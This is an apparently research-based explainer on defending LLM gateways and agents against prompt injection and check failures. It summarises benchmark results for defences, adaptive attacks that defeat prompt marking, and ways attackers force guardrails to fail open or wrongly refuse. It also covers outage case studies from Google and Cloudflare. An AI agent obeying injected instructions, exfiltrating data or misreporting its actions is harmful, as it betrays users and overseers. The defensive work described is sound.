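The second step can't rely on the stated purpose, because an injected instruction can supply an acceptable one. The origin of the values is harder to fake. The supplier's address appears only in the proposal, so the engine would refuse to send anything there, while Lee's address comes from a source the policy trusts.

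With AGENTCAP in place, none of the about 2,000 attacks in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, succeeded against agents using GPT-5.4. AgentDojo simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work. Across the models tested, agents under attack completed their real tasks at a rate within 4.18 percentage points of the rate without AGENTCAP. However, Suresh and Gao wrote the policies for the benchmarks' tools themselves. A company would have to write policies for its own tools, and one wrongly trusted source would let an attacker's value through.

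*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) has a separate model write the policy from the user's request before that model can see any untrusted text. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, this reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0% and lowered performance on ordinary tasks by 2 percentage points. If a user asks the agent to pay whoever a particular bill names, ToolFence accepts a recipient taken from that bill and rejects one from any other source. If the bill is forged, the payment would presumably go through, because the user chose to rely on it.

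Most of this evidence comes from attacks that researchers wrote before the defence existed. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, on a similar system called Progent. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded even less often, at 2.6%. But the agent used a small model, and the researchers suspect that disguising the instruction also made the agent less likely to follow it. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

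*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that even a perfect rule checker has to work from an estimate of what the user wants. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) limits the damage from a bad estimate by using the estimate only to reduce the agent's existing rights. The agent may then refuse something Dana wanted, but it can't gain access she never had.

In a divided gateway, the tool connector is the natural place for these checks. Shell commands on Dana's laptop still need a local gate.

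### Keeping secrets out of the model's context

If a password is in the prompt, an injected instruction can lead the model to reveal it in an answer or a tool call, just as it can with a customer list. A vault avoids this by keeping the credential away from the model and attaching it only when a request leaves for the service, much as the forwarder in a divided gateway attaches provider keys.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues) describes a September 2026 test of such a vault. The agent's code runs in a sandbox and receives only the names of "connectors", such as one for GitHub. When the code calls GitHub, the vault adds the credential outside the sandbox, and only to requests for GitHub's address.

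The researchers ran two experiments, one with a GitHub connector and one with a connector for a public economic data service. They specified the expected result of each probe beforehand.

| What the sandboxed code tried | What happened |
|---|---|
| Search its environment variables and the usual credential files | It found no credential |
| Inspect its own GitHub request before sending it | The request contained no credential |
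| Call GitHub through the connector | The call succeeded |
| Call three services that repeat back whatever they receive | The replies contained no credential |
| Call OpenAI, for which it had no connector | OpenAI refused the call because it had no credential |
| Contact the AWS and Google Cloud metadata services | Both attempts timed out |

All 16 security probes gave the expected result. The economic data connector failed because the vault put the key in a header instead of the web address, where the service expected it. The failure leaked nothing, but it shows that a vault needs the right settings for each service.

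This was a small test by the vault's own developers at Corvic AI. They didn't test whether a redirect could carry the credential to another address, an important gap given how LiteLLM leaked provider keys. They also didn't run a prompt injection benchmark. Still, the design should make it much harder for an injected instruction to steal a credential.

The vault hides the credential from the agent but does much less to stop an injected instruction from using it. If Dana's GitHub connector can delete repositories, the agent can delete one without seeing the key. It could also post private data publicly on GitHub, since that request goes to the permitted address. On a risk scale of up to 25, Kenney and colleagues estimate that the vault reduces the danger from a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but from a connector with too many rights only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers'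 own judgments, but the difference between the two reductions makes sense. A company that installs a vault still has to limit what each credential can do and check each call.

### Signing parts of the prompt

Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, tries to mark the boundary between instructions and data inside the prompt. The application wraps each part in a pair of tags, called a fence. The opening tag labels the part as instructions, content or data, and rates it as trusted, partially trusted or untrusted. It can also give the source and time. The application then signs the text and its labels together:

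**σ = Sign(SK, H(C ‖ M))**

Here *C* is the text, *M* is the set of labels, *H* is again SHA-256 and *SK* is the application's private key. Dana's request would go in a trusted fence, and the supplier's proposal in an untrusted one.

The gateway checks every signature and rejects the whole prompt if any fence fails the check. The model should then follow instructions in trusted fences and treat everything in untrusted fences as material to read.

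No current model has been trained on these fences, so Peh simulated the training by adding six rules to the start of the prompt, including one never to treat untrusted text as instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then rated restaurant reviews, half of which contained a fake system instruction to give a rating of 100.

| Model | Successful attacks without fences or rules | Successful attacks with both |
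|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 119 of 150 (79.3%) | 0 of 150 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 141 of 150 (94.0%) | 0 of 150 |
| **Both** | **260 of 300 (86.7%)** | **0 of 300** |

Creating and checking the fences took 2.24 milliseconds per request. In a separate test, Peh put a forged trusted fence inside a review, and the gateway rejected the prompt because the signature was invalid.

The drop from 86.7% to zero doesn't show that the signatures helped, because the second condition added both the fences and the rules, and Peh didn't test the same rules with unsigned tags. None of the 300 attacks forged a tag, so the gateway had no forgeries to catch. The models can't verify signatures themselves, so they might well have performed the same with plain tags. The only test of the signatures was the single forged fence, where the result follows from the cryptography.

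Signatures are most useful when parts of a prompt pass through several systems before reaching the gateway. But each signature covers only one part and its labels. Someone who can edit the assembled prompt could remove a signed part, reorder the parts, or reuse one from another prompt without invalidating any signature. An additional signature over the whole prompt, including a unique value, would make these changes detectable.

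A signature also can't correct a mistake made before signing. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a group of agents that split up a user's request. The first agent listed the user's requirements, and trusted code signed the list and later checked the final decision against it. When an attacker altered the list on its way to the other agents, no run with signatures ended in a decision that broke the requirements.

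The researchers then added one hostile line before the signing step. The share of runs that ended in a bad decision rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with one model, from 11.1% to 63.9% with another, and from 16.7% to 97.2% with a third. In every bad run under attack, the list was already wrong when the code signed it. Similarly, if an application mistakenly labels the supplier's proposal as trusted, the gateway will accept its fence.

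### Can a model be made to respect the boundary?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of Prompt Fencing or an adaptive attack on it. The closest evidence concerns Spotlighting, another method that marks parts of a prompt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that a fixed set of attacks on Spotlighting succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Peh's 0% attack success rate also came from a fixed set, so it should carry little weight against an attacker who can keep trying.

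Models built or trained to recognise boundaries may do better. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) describes a model that carries the origin of each piece of text through its internal processing. Attacks succeeded at most 0.6% of the time across four sets of tests, compared with 4.1% to 22.4% for ordinary delimiters. *LTBD* (2026) reports a worst case of 0.48% against forged boundary markers, but that model was trained on the same five kinds of forgery used in the test. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) found that a trained model follows instructions in marked data if the developer tells it to follow the steps in a document. People often want an agent to do this, for example with an installation guide.

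*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) compares relying on a model's obedience with using a control outside the model. Adaptive attacks reduced the share of injections that the defence resisted from 94% to 87%. But all 12 attempts to get an action authorised failed, because authorisation didn't depend on the model.

Signatures are therefore more useful when they control actions. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026) describes a design in which only signed instructions can authorise a tool call. If the model obeys the supplier's hidden line, the call still fails because nobody signed an instruction to send the customer list. The company then has to work out in advance which calls Dana's request permits. AGENTCAP and ToolFence have the same problem.

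### What identity binding still provides

Identity binding makes an injection easier to investigate, because the log can show that Dana's agent sent the email. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for signed delegation records, can reveal an action with no matching record or a forged step. It can't detect a genuine agent that follows an injected instruction and records a misleading description of what it did. The log also doesn't prove that Dana wanted the email sent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a signed token proves only that a key delegated authority.

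Separate identities also let the company give each agent fewer rights. Dana's summarising agent needs only to read one proposal and email one colleague. If its token covers only those actions, an ordinary permission check stops it from opening the customer list, even if the hostile text goes undetected. For this reason, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Designing Prompt Injection-Resilient LLMs* (2026) recommends separate identities for different functions. It also recommends a fresh authorisation check before a model's output triggers an action.

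If a task does need customer data, limits on the token can reduce the loss. Suppose the list has 20,000 records and the token allows ten lookups of one record each. A successful injection can then expose at most ten records through that token, provided the agent can't keep getting new tokens. AGENTCAP also uses the agent's identity to cut off its access. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and each refused or abnormal call reduces the score by 30%. Three such calls in a row reduce it to 0.274, below the 0.3 threshold at which the system revokes all of the agent's tokens.

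## What should a gateway do when a check cannot run?

Any of the checks described so far can stop working. The policy engine that approves Dana's tool calls might crash, a guardrail might run out of memory, or a network fault might cut the gateway off from the company's sign-in service. The gateway still has to handle the requests that arrive in the meantime.

### Refusals and missing answers

A check can approve a request, refuse it, or give no usable answer because it crashed, timed out or returned something garbled. Software often treats no usable answer as a refusal. TianPan.co's blog post *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* describes a safety classifier that times out. The surrounding code turns the timeout into a generic error, and the error handler sends the user a refusal. Every request fails even though the model is working, and nobody deliberately chose that behaviour.

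The gateway should use a backup filter or model only when the first one returns no answer, and it should treat a refusal as final. If it sent refused prompts to a backup filter, an attacker would get a second chance to have each one approved. Similarly, when a provider declines a prompt on safety grounds, the gateway shouldn't send that prompt to a more permissive model.

The caller needs to know whether the check refused the request or could not run, because an agent should retry after an outage but not after a refusal. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, returns a reason code when it rejects an action, and the code can distinguish an invalid signature from an error in the policy checker.

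If the guardrail fails on one prompt but handles all the others, that prompt probably caused the crash or timeout and may be an attack. The gateway should refuse it, and treat the guardrail as down only if it also fails on a simple test prompt.

### What engineers mean by fail-safe and fail-operational

Vehicle engineers have long had to plan for parts that fail in use. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that they used the same terms in conflicting ways, and proposed definitions based on a safe state, meaning one that poses no unreasonable risk:

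- A fail-safe system stops doing its job and moves to a defined condition that is safe.
- A fail-degraded system keeps doing its job safely but less well. An example is a car engine's limp-home mode, which lets the driver finish a trip at reduced speed.
- A fail-operational system keeps doing its job safely at full performance.

Other engineers use "fail-operational" more broadly. Stolte and colleagues quote Kopetz, who applies it to systems that "provide a minimal level of service even in the case of a failure". The broader meaning suits a gateway, which can often safely offer part of its service when it can't offer all of it.

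The right choice depends on whether stopping is safe. A car can usually pull over, but an aircraft in flight can't stop, so its essential controls have to keep working. According to Stolte and colleagues, NASA uses "fail-safe" both for ending an operation safely after a failure and for keeping control of it.

When a check cannot run, a gateway should usually refuse the request, since a refused request leaks nothing. But some users depend on the service continuing. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan et al., 2026) describes PayPal's gateway, which carries more than 2,000 customer voice calls at once. A call can last 30 minutes, so a server that is about to shut down stops accepting new calls and waits up to an hour for existing ones to end.

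Stolte and colleagues' example of electronic steering shows how a part can stop safely while the system continues. Two motors turn the wheels. If one fails, it goes slack so it can't work against the other, and the car keeps steering. If the remaining motor can supply all the required force, performance doesn't drop. In the same way, a broken guardrail worker can stop giving verdicts while a second worker takes over.

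They also define these terms for particular combinations of faults. A gateway may be able to handle losing its guardrail, but not losing both its guardrail and its logs at the same time.

### When an attacker causes the failure

These definitions come from a field that mostly plans for accidents, but a gateway also has to plan for people who break a check on purpose. *Reliability, Security, and AI risk* gives the example of an electronic lock that opens when the power fails, so that people can get out. A burglar can open it by cutting the power. A lock that stays shut without power keeps the burglar out, but it can also trap people inside.

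Web browsers had a similar problem with revoked certificates. A browser could ask an online service whether a site's certificate was still valid, but it usually accepted the certificate if no answer came. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post by a developer of Google's Chrome browser, points out that an attacker who can intercept a user's traffic can usually block that query too. An earlier ImperialViolet post (2012) compares such a check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". If browsers had failed closed, however, anyone who knocked out the checking service could have made many websites unreachable.

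Both attacks also work on an LLM gateway. If a guardrail fails open, an attacker can overload it and then send a prompt that it would have blocked. If it fails closed, the attacker can overload it to stop the service. An attacker may also be able to block legitimate requests without taking the guardrail down. TianPan.co cites research in which strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, wrongly reject more than 97% of the requests that contained them. An attacker could plant such a string in a prompt template that many users share. A backup wouldn't help here, because the classifier still responds, but with the wrong answer.

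Degraded mode must therefore never permit what normal mode forbids. If *N* is the set of requests the gateway would allow with every check working, and *D* is the set it allows in degraded mode, the rule is:

**D ⊆ N**

An attacker who breaks a check can then reduce the service but can't gain access.

The gateway doesn't know what the missing check would have decided, so the rule is hard to follow exactly. It can use an independent backup check that is at least as strict. Otherwise, it can allow only requests that the missing check would always have approved. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) takes a similar approach to controlling data centres. If the simulation that validates changes is unavailable, the controller may take only actions that don't increase power use, move workloads or change routing.

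AuthGuard-R also defines a short list of emergency actions for when its authorisation program fails. The robot then rejects ordinary actions but may still stop moving, release a dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or ask a person for help. A separate policy sets narrow conditions for each emergency action. AuthGuard-R warns against letting the robot carry out the model's raw instructions when the authorisation program crashes.

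### How much time is at stake

Suppose a gateway requires five checks on every request. Each check is available 99.9% of the time, and the checks fail independently. The share of time when all five are available is:

**0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995, or 99.5%**

A 30-day month has 720 hours, so at least one check cannot run for about 3.6 hours. During that time, a gateway that fails closed refuses every request, while one that fails open handles traffic without a full set of checks.

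If each check also has a local backup that is available 99% of the time, a check and its backup are both down for 0.001 × 0.01, or 0.00001, of the time. For all five pairs, that comes to about 0.00005 of the month, or two minutes. A backup that is down for seven hours a month is therefore still very useful, as long as its outages don't tend to coincide with the main check's.

A check and its backup often fail for the same reason, such as an outage in a cloud region they share or a faulty update sent to both. If one in ten of each check's failures also disables its backup, both are down for 0.0001 + (0.0009 × 0.01), or 0.000109, of the time. The monthly gap grows from two minutes to 24.

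| Arrangement of the five checks | Time per month without a full set |
|---|---:|
| No backups, independent failures | 3.6 hours |
| Backups, independent failures | 2 minutes |
| Backups, with one failure in ten disabling both | 24 minutes |
| No backups, with all five checks always failing together | 43 minutes |

The last row is better than the first for a gateway that fails closed, because the gateway refuses requests for 43 minutes instead of 3.6 hours. But a gateway that fails open would handle those 43 minutes of traffic with no checks. If the checks failed independently, four of the five would usually still be running during an outage.

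*The Calculus of Service Availability*, an article on Google's practices, states that failures are always somewhat correlated in practice, and that two different systems near each other may protect better than two copies of one system far apart. Hidden dependencies are another shared cause of failure. A USENIX article describes how Google searched for important services that relied on internal systems with no reliability guarantees. Microsoft runs its backup sign-in service on a separate cloud and network path, according to *Advancing service resilience in Azure Active Directory with its backup authentication service*. An attacker can also cause both a check and its backup to fail, since someone who has knocked out the first will probably try the second.

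Google's rule of thumb is that each critical dependency needs one more 9 of availability than the service it supports. For a gateway that aims for 99.9%, each of the five checks should be available 99.99% of the time. Their combined outages would then use up about half of the 43 minutes of downtime that the target allows each month. Google's article also suggests failing open to compensate for an unreliable dependency. That is reasonable for a feature such as product recommendations, but an access check that failed open would break the *D ⊆ N* rule.

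AWS's *Availability with dependencies* warns that multiplying availabilities in this way gives only a rough order of magnitude. The method is still useful for comparing designs, because it shows that a modest backup helps a great deal and that shared causes of failure can cancel much of the benefit.

### A worked design for degraded mode

The company should decide in advance what to do about each failure. A NIST security control, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures*, calls for procedures that alert staff to a failure and give them specific instructions. The following table shows an example design for the divided gateway described earlier. The time limits are illustrative, and each company should set its own.

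| What fails | What continues | What stops | Time limit | Way back to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity service | Requests with unexpired credentials that the gateway can verify locally | New sign-ins and administrative changes | Until the credential expires, plus 30 minutes for text answers only | Apply missed revocations, then renew credentials gradually |
| Policy engine | Requests that the last signed policy allows, within a small local budget | New permissions and policy changes | Four hours after the policy was signed | Load the newest signed policy and recheck open sessions |
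| Guardrail model | Text answers without tool calls, if a local filter approves the prompt and answer | Tool calls, and any data that requires the full guardrail | 30 minutes | Test the guardrail on known good and bad prompts, then restore tool calls |
| Log store | Ordinary requests, with signed records in a local queue | Administrative changes and high-risk tool calls | 15 minutes, or until the queue is full | Upload the records and check for gaps |
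| Attestation | Sessions in which the client has already verified the enclave | New sessions, so the client releases no prompts without attestation | The session's normal length, at most one hour | Attest again before sending anything |
| Model provider | Requests to an approved fallback model | Requests with no approved fallback, and answers that have already begun | One fallback attempt per request | Send a few trial requests, then return traffic gradually |

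If two components fail, the gateway should apply the restrictions in both rows and the shorter time limit. When a time limit runs out, it should refuse the affected requests.

Attestation has no backup in this design because nothing else can show the client what code the enclave is running, and the client can't take back a prompt it has sent. Other data protection checks should also block the request if they can't run. At PayPal, the gateway doesn't send a request if the filter for personal and payment data can't finish. Manuja's talk gives a toxicity filter as an example of a check that an application might run without. That may be acceptable for an internal coding assistant, but a service for children should refuse the request.

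Text-only answers are safer than tool calls because a person reads the text before anything happens. To enforce text-only answers, the gateway has to remove tool definitions from the request and reject any tool call that still appears in the answer. The agent also shouldn't automatically load images or links in the text, because a web address can carry private data to an attacker.

### Using the last signed policy

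A cached policy lets the gateway keep making decisions when it can't reach the policy engine. In a secure version of this arrangement:

1. The company signs each policy and includes a version number and an expiry time.
2. Every copy of the gateway downloads the policy and checks the signature. It rejects any version older than the one it already has.
3. If the new policy won't load, the gateway keeps the previous one.
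4. If the policy expires before a new one arrives, the gateway stops using it.

Without an expiry time, an attacker who can block updates could keep an old, more permissive policy in force. The version check stops the attacker from replaying an old policy that is still correctly signed.

PayPal's gateway keeps using the last working version of its policy if an update fails to load. The policy bundle also includes a snapshot of the company's reporting lines, which the gateway can use if the staff directory is unavailable. But a gateway process won't start if its first policy is invalid, so a copy started during an outage needs a valid policy on its own disk. Otherwise, restarting a server could turn a partial outage into a complete one.

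Budgets are harder to cache because spending changes with every request. Suppose a team has $100 left and the gateway runs as ten copies. If each copy relies on the cached total, the team could spend up to $1,000. Giving each copy a $10 allowance instead keeps the team within its budget, but one copy may refuse requests while another has money left.

### What cached credentials cost in revocation time

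Cached decisions bend the *D ⊆ N* rule, because the gateway may accept someone whose access the company has just withdrawn. Suppose credentials last for a time *T*, and the gateway accepts expired ones for a further grace period *G* when it can't reach the identity service. A credential that the company revokes immediately after issuing it may then work for almost:

**T + G**

With the limits in the table and one-hour tokens, that comes to 90 minutes. Suppose Dana's laptop receives a token at 9:00, a thief copies the token and its private key, and the company revokes the token at 9:01. The gateway verifies tokens locally, so the revocation doesn't reach it. The identity service fails at 9:50, and the gateway extends the token's expiry from 10:00 to 10:30. The thief might have caused the failure in order to get the extra 30 minutes.

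The limit holds only if each token has a fixed final expiry. If every outage started a new grace period, an attacker could keep a token valid by causing one outage after another. Similarly, if a backup service issues a new token with a full life of *T* at the last moment of the grace period, the total grows to 2*T* + *G*. Backup tokens should therefore expire when the grace period does. These limits also depend on the gateway's clock, so the gateway should treat an unreliable clock as a failed check.

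Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service for companies, is a large-scale example of such a system. During an outage, a backup service issues new tokens for existing sessions, which account for more than 90% of authentications. Microsoft's *Backup authentication system* states that this covers only users who have signed in to the same application on the same device within the past three days.

According to Microsoft's *Resilience defaults*, the backup service can't recheck a user's role, group, country or risk level in real time. By default, it uses the information from the start of the session. Someone who became an administrator after signing in might therefore avoid a login check that the company requires of administrators. A company can disable this default for a policy, and the service then denies access when it can't check a condition. But a policy meant for one group may then block everybody,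 because the service can't tell who belongs to the group.

Three days would be a very long grace period for a gateway that holds provider keys. Microsoft reduces the risk by sending revocation events to the backup service, which then refuses the affected users even during an outage. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that, for email, the same system can end a session within minutes instead of leaving it open for up to an hour. A gateway could receive a signed list of revoked credentials over a separate connection. The delay would then be *T* + *G* only if both the identity service and the list failed. The list also needs an expiry time, because an attacker could block it.

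A company can also shorten *T*. ImperialViolet recommended this for web certificates in 2014, and the certificate authority Let's Encrypt now offers certificates that last 160 hours, according to Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates*. Let's Encrypt also announced in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* that it would end its online revocation checks.

Credentials with shorter lifetimes expire sooner in an outage, but renewing them early can offset some of this. If a program replaces its one-hour token after 30 minutes, it always has at least 30 minutes left when an outage begins, so it can keep running through a half-hour outage without a grace period.

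### Circuit breakers and fallback models

When a model provider or a guardrail is down, the gateway shouldn't make every caller wait for a timeout. A circuit breaker prevents this by counting failures and no longer sending requests to a service that keeps failing. After a cool-down period, it lets a few trial requests through. It restores normal traffic if they succeed and starts another cool-down if they fail.

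A circuit breaker on a guardrail should switch the gateway to degraded mode or refuse the request. If it skipped the guardrail instead, an attacker could disable that protection for several minutes by causing a few timeouts.

Manuja points out that the gateway's designers must also decide where to keep the failure count. If 20 copies of a gateway keep separate counts and each stops using a provider after five failures, as many as 100 requests may fail before every copy has stopped. With a shared count, all the copies could stop after five failures in total. But the shared count is another component that can fail, and an intruder who can change it could make the gateway stop using a healthy provider.

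Retries need limits because they multiply. If the agent, the gateway and the forwarder each try a request three times, the provider may receive it 27 times while it is already struggling. PayPal's gateway retries once, and only when it can't connect or the provider reports that its service is unavailable. It returns other errors to the caller.

Sending a request to another model also changes who receives the prompt and which model writes the answer. Suppose a company allows customer records to go to provider A, which deletes prompts immediately, but not to provider B, which keeps them for 30 days. If the gateway switches to B when A fails, it will send customer records to B in violation of the company's policy. An attacker with a stolen token could trigger the switch by using up the company's rate limit at A.

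A fallback model needs permission to receive the same kind of data as the preferred model, in the same countries and with the same retention rules. If the fallback is more likely to follow hidden instructions, it shouldn't get the same tools just because the preferred model is unavailable. The company should test its guardrails with the fallback model before approving it for tool calls. A contract enforced in an enclave, like the one Wang and Tian designed, can stop the operator from adding unapproved fallbacks.

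NHI Management Group's *What breaks when AI gateway failover is not governed consistently?* argues that switching to a backup route can give callers more access than they had before if that route has weaker authentication, logging, rate limits or approval rules. The backup route should also have its own keys, so that revoking a stolen key on one route doesn't shut down both.

Even an approved fallback may not work smoothly. Manuja notes that models can differ in their tool-call formats, token limits and reasons for stopping, so the company has to test each route. Teams also often give the backup too little capacity. Manuja recommends giving it more spare capacity than the main provider, because there is no further fallback if the backup fails.

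### Keeping records when the log store is down

PayPal's engineers decided that a monitoring failure should never stop traffic, so their metrics service fails open. That makes sense for response times and error counts. An audit log is different, because an intruder may disable it to hide what they do next.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) includes an optional control for audit log failures. As CSF Tools' *AU-5* describes it, the organisation must shut the system down fully or partly, or run it in a degraded mode, unless it has another way to keep records. A local queue can keep them for a limited time.

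The local queue's limit depends on the size of the records. At 50 requests per second and 4 KB per record, a gateway produces about 180 MB in 15 minutes. If it also stores full prompts averaging 400 KB, it produces about 18 GB. The queue should therefore record who called, which model answered, which tools the model requested and the result of each check, but not the full text.

An attacker might try to fill the queue with junk requests, so the gateway should limit how much of the queue each caller can use. It should never delete old records to make room. When the queue is full, it should refuse requests that need a record. It should also number the records and link them in a hash chain, so that after the outage the log store can detect any that are missing. An intruder who controls the program that writes the records could still create a new, consistent set, so the worked design stops administrative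 changes and high-risk tool calls until the log store returns.

At PayPal, Sasidharan and colleagues first sent usage records through an in-memory queue, which silently lost data when it filled up, when a server shut down or when a caller disconnected early. They then moved the records to the proxy's access log, which the system writes to disk, so a crash can now lose only the last few seconds of records.

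### Emergency overrides

Degraded mode will sometimes be too strict, such as when the security team needs a model's help to analyse an attack while the policy engine is down. If the company has no plan for this, somebody may use an administrator's account to turn off the checks for everyone. The log then shows only a routine administrator login, and people can easily forget to turn the checks back on. Temporary exceptions can also help an attacker, as LiteLLM's relaxed release rule did in October.

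A safer override uses an identity that exists only for emergencies:

1. Before any outage, the company creates emergency credentials with private keys in physical security devices. Its signed policy lists exactly what each credential permits.
2. During the outage, one person requests an override and a second person approves it. Both sign with their devices.
3. The gateway verifies the signatures locally, because the sign-in service may be the part that has failed.
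4. The override applies to a named task and expires after 30 minutes. An extension requires new signatures.
5. The gateway alerts the security team and records every request made under the override.

This procedure follows the *D ⊆ N* rule because the company's policy gave the emergency identity those rights in advance. The override should never turn off logging or let prompts reach an enclave that the client hasn't verified.

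PayPal has similar safeguards for ordinary policy changes. Administrators can't approve their own requests, and the system can tie an approval to the exact change that the reviewer saw. An emergency override needs both, because people under pressure are more likely to approve a request without reading it closely.

### Is it simpler just to refuse?

The design above has six components that can fail, which gives 63 combinations with at least one failure. A gateway that always refuses when a check cannot run needs only one rule for all of them. That rule is much easier to test than a separate rule for each combination, and it gives an attacker no degraded mode to exploit.

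Jacob Gabrielson, an Amazon engineer, warns in AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* that fallback code rarely runs, so its bugs can stay hidden for months or years and then appear during an outage. Around 2001, Amazon's shopping website began showing delivery times, which it took from caches. If a cache failed, web servers queried the main database instead. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. The extra queries locked up the database, which took down the whole website and stopped Amazon's warehouses worldwide. Without the fallback, customers would only have missed the delivery times.

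PayPal's results also support simple rules. Its gateway refuses requests when an access or data protection check can't run, yet Sasidharan and colleagues report 99.999% availability, which allows about 26 seconds of downtime a month. However, this is the company's own measure of availability to the business, and a small company without PayPal's large engineering team may not be able to make its checks that reliable.

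Refusing every request when a check cannot run also creates risks. Developers who can't use the gateway may connect directly to a provider with their own keys, which avoids every check and leaves no record. Refusing every request also lets anyone who can disable one check stop all of the company's AI services.

Some degraded modes also avoid Gabrielson's objection because they don't need separate code. PayPal's gateway verifies one kind of token locally on every request, without calling the service that issued it. If that service fails, existing tokens keep working and the gateway doesn't have to switch to a fallback. Gabrielson recommends this approach. AWS sends credentials to its customers' virtual machines ahead of time, and they stay valid for hours, so a short delivery failure has no effect.

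If a company needs a separate fallback, Gabrielson advises using it as often as possible in normal operation. A backup guardrail could screen some of each day's traffic alongside the main one, so the company can compare their results. Staff could also disconnect one component at a time on a schedule and check that the gateway applies the right restrictions. Some services are difficult to test this way. For example, Microsoft tests its backup sign-in service every month, but customers can't test it themselves.

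A sensible first step is to refuse requests whenever a required check cannot run. The company can then add local token verification and signed policies, which the gateway uses every day anyway. It should add the text-only mode and fallback models later, if outages are costly enough to justify them and it has the staff to keep testing them.

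## What have outages and attacks shown about failure modes?

The most detailed public reports of failed checks come from Google Cloud and Cloudflare. The companies run general cloud services and web proxies, not LLM gateways, but their systems also check requests before passing them on. Both had large outages in 2025 because one of those checks received bad data.

### A faulty policy that spread worldwide

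Google's system for authorising API requests relies on a program called Service Control, which checks policies and quotas. Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), explains how it failed on 12 June 2025:

1. On 29 May, Google added a new quota check. It released the code one region at a time, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, so the gradual release never tested it.
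2. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database.
3. Quotas apply worldwide, so the database copied the policy to every region within seconds.
4. The new code couldn't handle the blank fields. Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had turned off the new check everywhere within 40. Smaller regions then recovered, but in some larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they depended on. The copies had no randomised backoff, which would have made each one wait a random and growing time before trying again. Engineers had to limit how many copies could start, and the slowest region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

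The outage also disabled the system Google uses to report outages, so Google's first public notice came about an hour late. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the failure spread to Cloudflare, where it affected a sign-in service and Workers AI, which runs AI models. An LLM gateway could likewise lose its main and backup providers at the same time if both depend on one cloud.

Google promised to split Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that API requests still go through when a check fails. Failing open is reasonable for the quota check that failed in June, because the worst result is that some customers exceed their quotas for a while. Google's report doesn't say whether authorisation checks will also fail open, which would be unsafe in an LLM gateway.

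### One fault with two failure modes

Cloudflare's proxies sit in front of many companies' websites. Their Bot Management module scores each request, and site owners can use the score to block automated visitors. The module regularly loads a new list of the traffic features it uses to calculate the score.

On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled that list with duplicates. It normally had about 60 features and now had more than the module's limit of 200. According to Cloudflare (2025), the company's two proxy versions reacted differently:

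- The new version crashed and returned errors to visitors.
- The old version kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Sites that blocked bots turned away many real visitors, while sites that didn't use the score noticed nothing.

The new proxy in effect failed closed, though not by design. The old proxy's failure is harder to guard against because the check still returned scores, but they were wrong. A timeout or circuit breaker would not have caught this, since both react to missing responses. Wrong scores caused trouble again on 3 December. A status notice copied in IsDown's *Outage in Cloudflare* (2025) warned that an incorrect score of 1 was blocking traffic.

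Some LLM guardrails return scores too, and the effect of a stuck score depends on what it measures. In the example settings in LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, the gateway flags any text that scores 0.5 or more, so a score stuck at zero would let everything through. Another LiteLLM guardrail uses a judge model and can block anything that scores below a threshold, in which case a score stuck at zero would block everything. A gateway should regularly send each guardrail a few prompts with known answers and treat a wrong verdict as a failure.

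Intermittent symptoms made Cloudflare's problem harder to diagnose. Cloudflare sent out a new list every five minutes, and at first only some of the database servers produced bad ones, so the network recovered and failed again as good and bad lists alternated. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time. They fixed the main problem at 14:30 UTC, about three hours after customers saw the first errors.

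Other Cloudflare products failed more safely. Most people couldn't sign in through Access, which controls who can reach a company's applications, but existing sessions kept working and nobody whose sign-in failed reached an application. The email security product lost one of its data sources and kept running with less accurate spam detection.

### Limiting how far a failure spreads

On 5 December, another bad configuration change disrupted 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare already released new software gradually, but it sent configuration changes to the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) sets out a plan to release configuration changes gradually too, and to review how every critical product behaves when something it depends on fails.

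Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that most internal configuration changes now go out in stages, and that an automatic system reverts them if it detects trouble. If a module can't read a new configuration, it keeps the last one that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If it has no old configuration, it fails open or closed depending on the product, and Bot Management fails open. Cloudflare also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, and updates the free customers' copies first.

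The plan also covers emergency access. During the outages, Cloudflare's own security systems kept engineers from the tools they needed. In November, customers also had trouble logging in to the dashboard because its login page used another Cloudflare product that was down. The company has since built backup authorisation routes for 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using them in April 2026.

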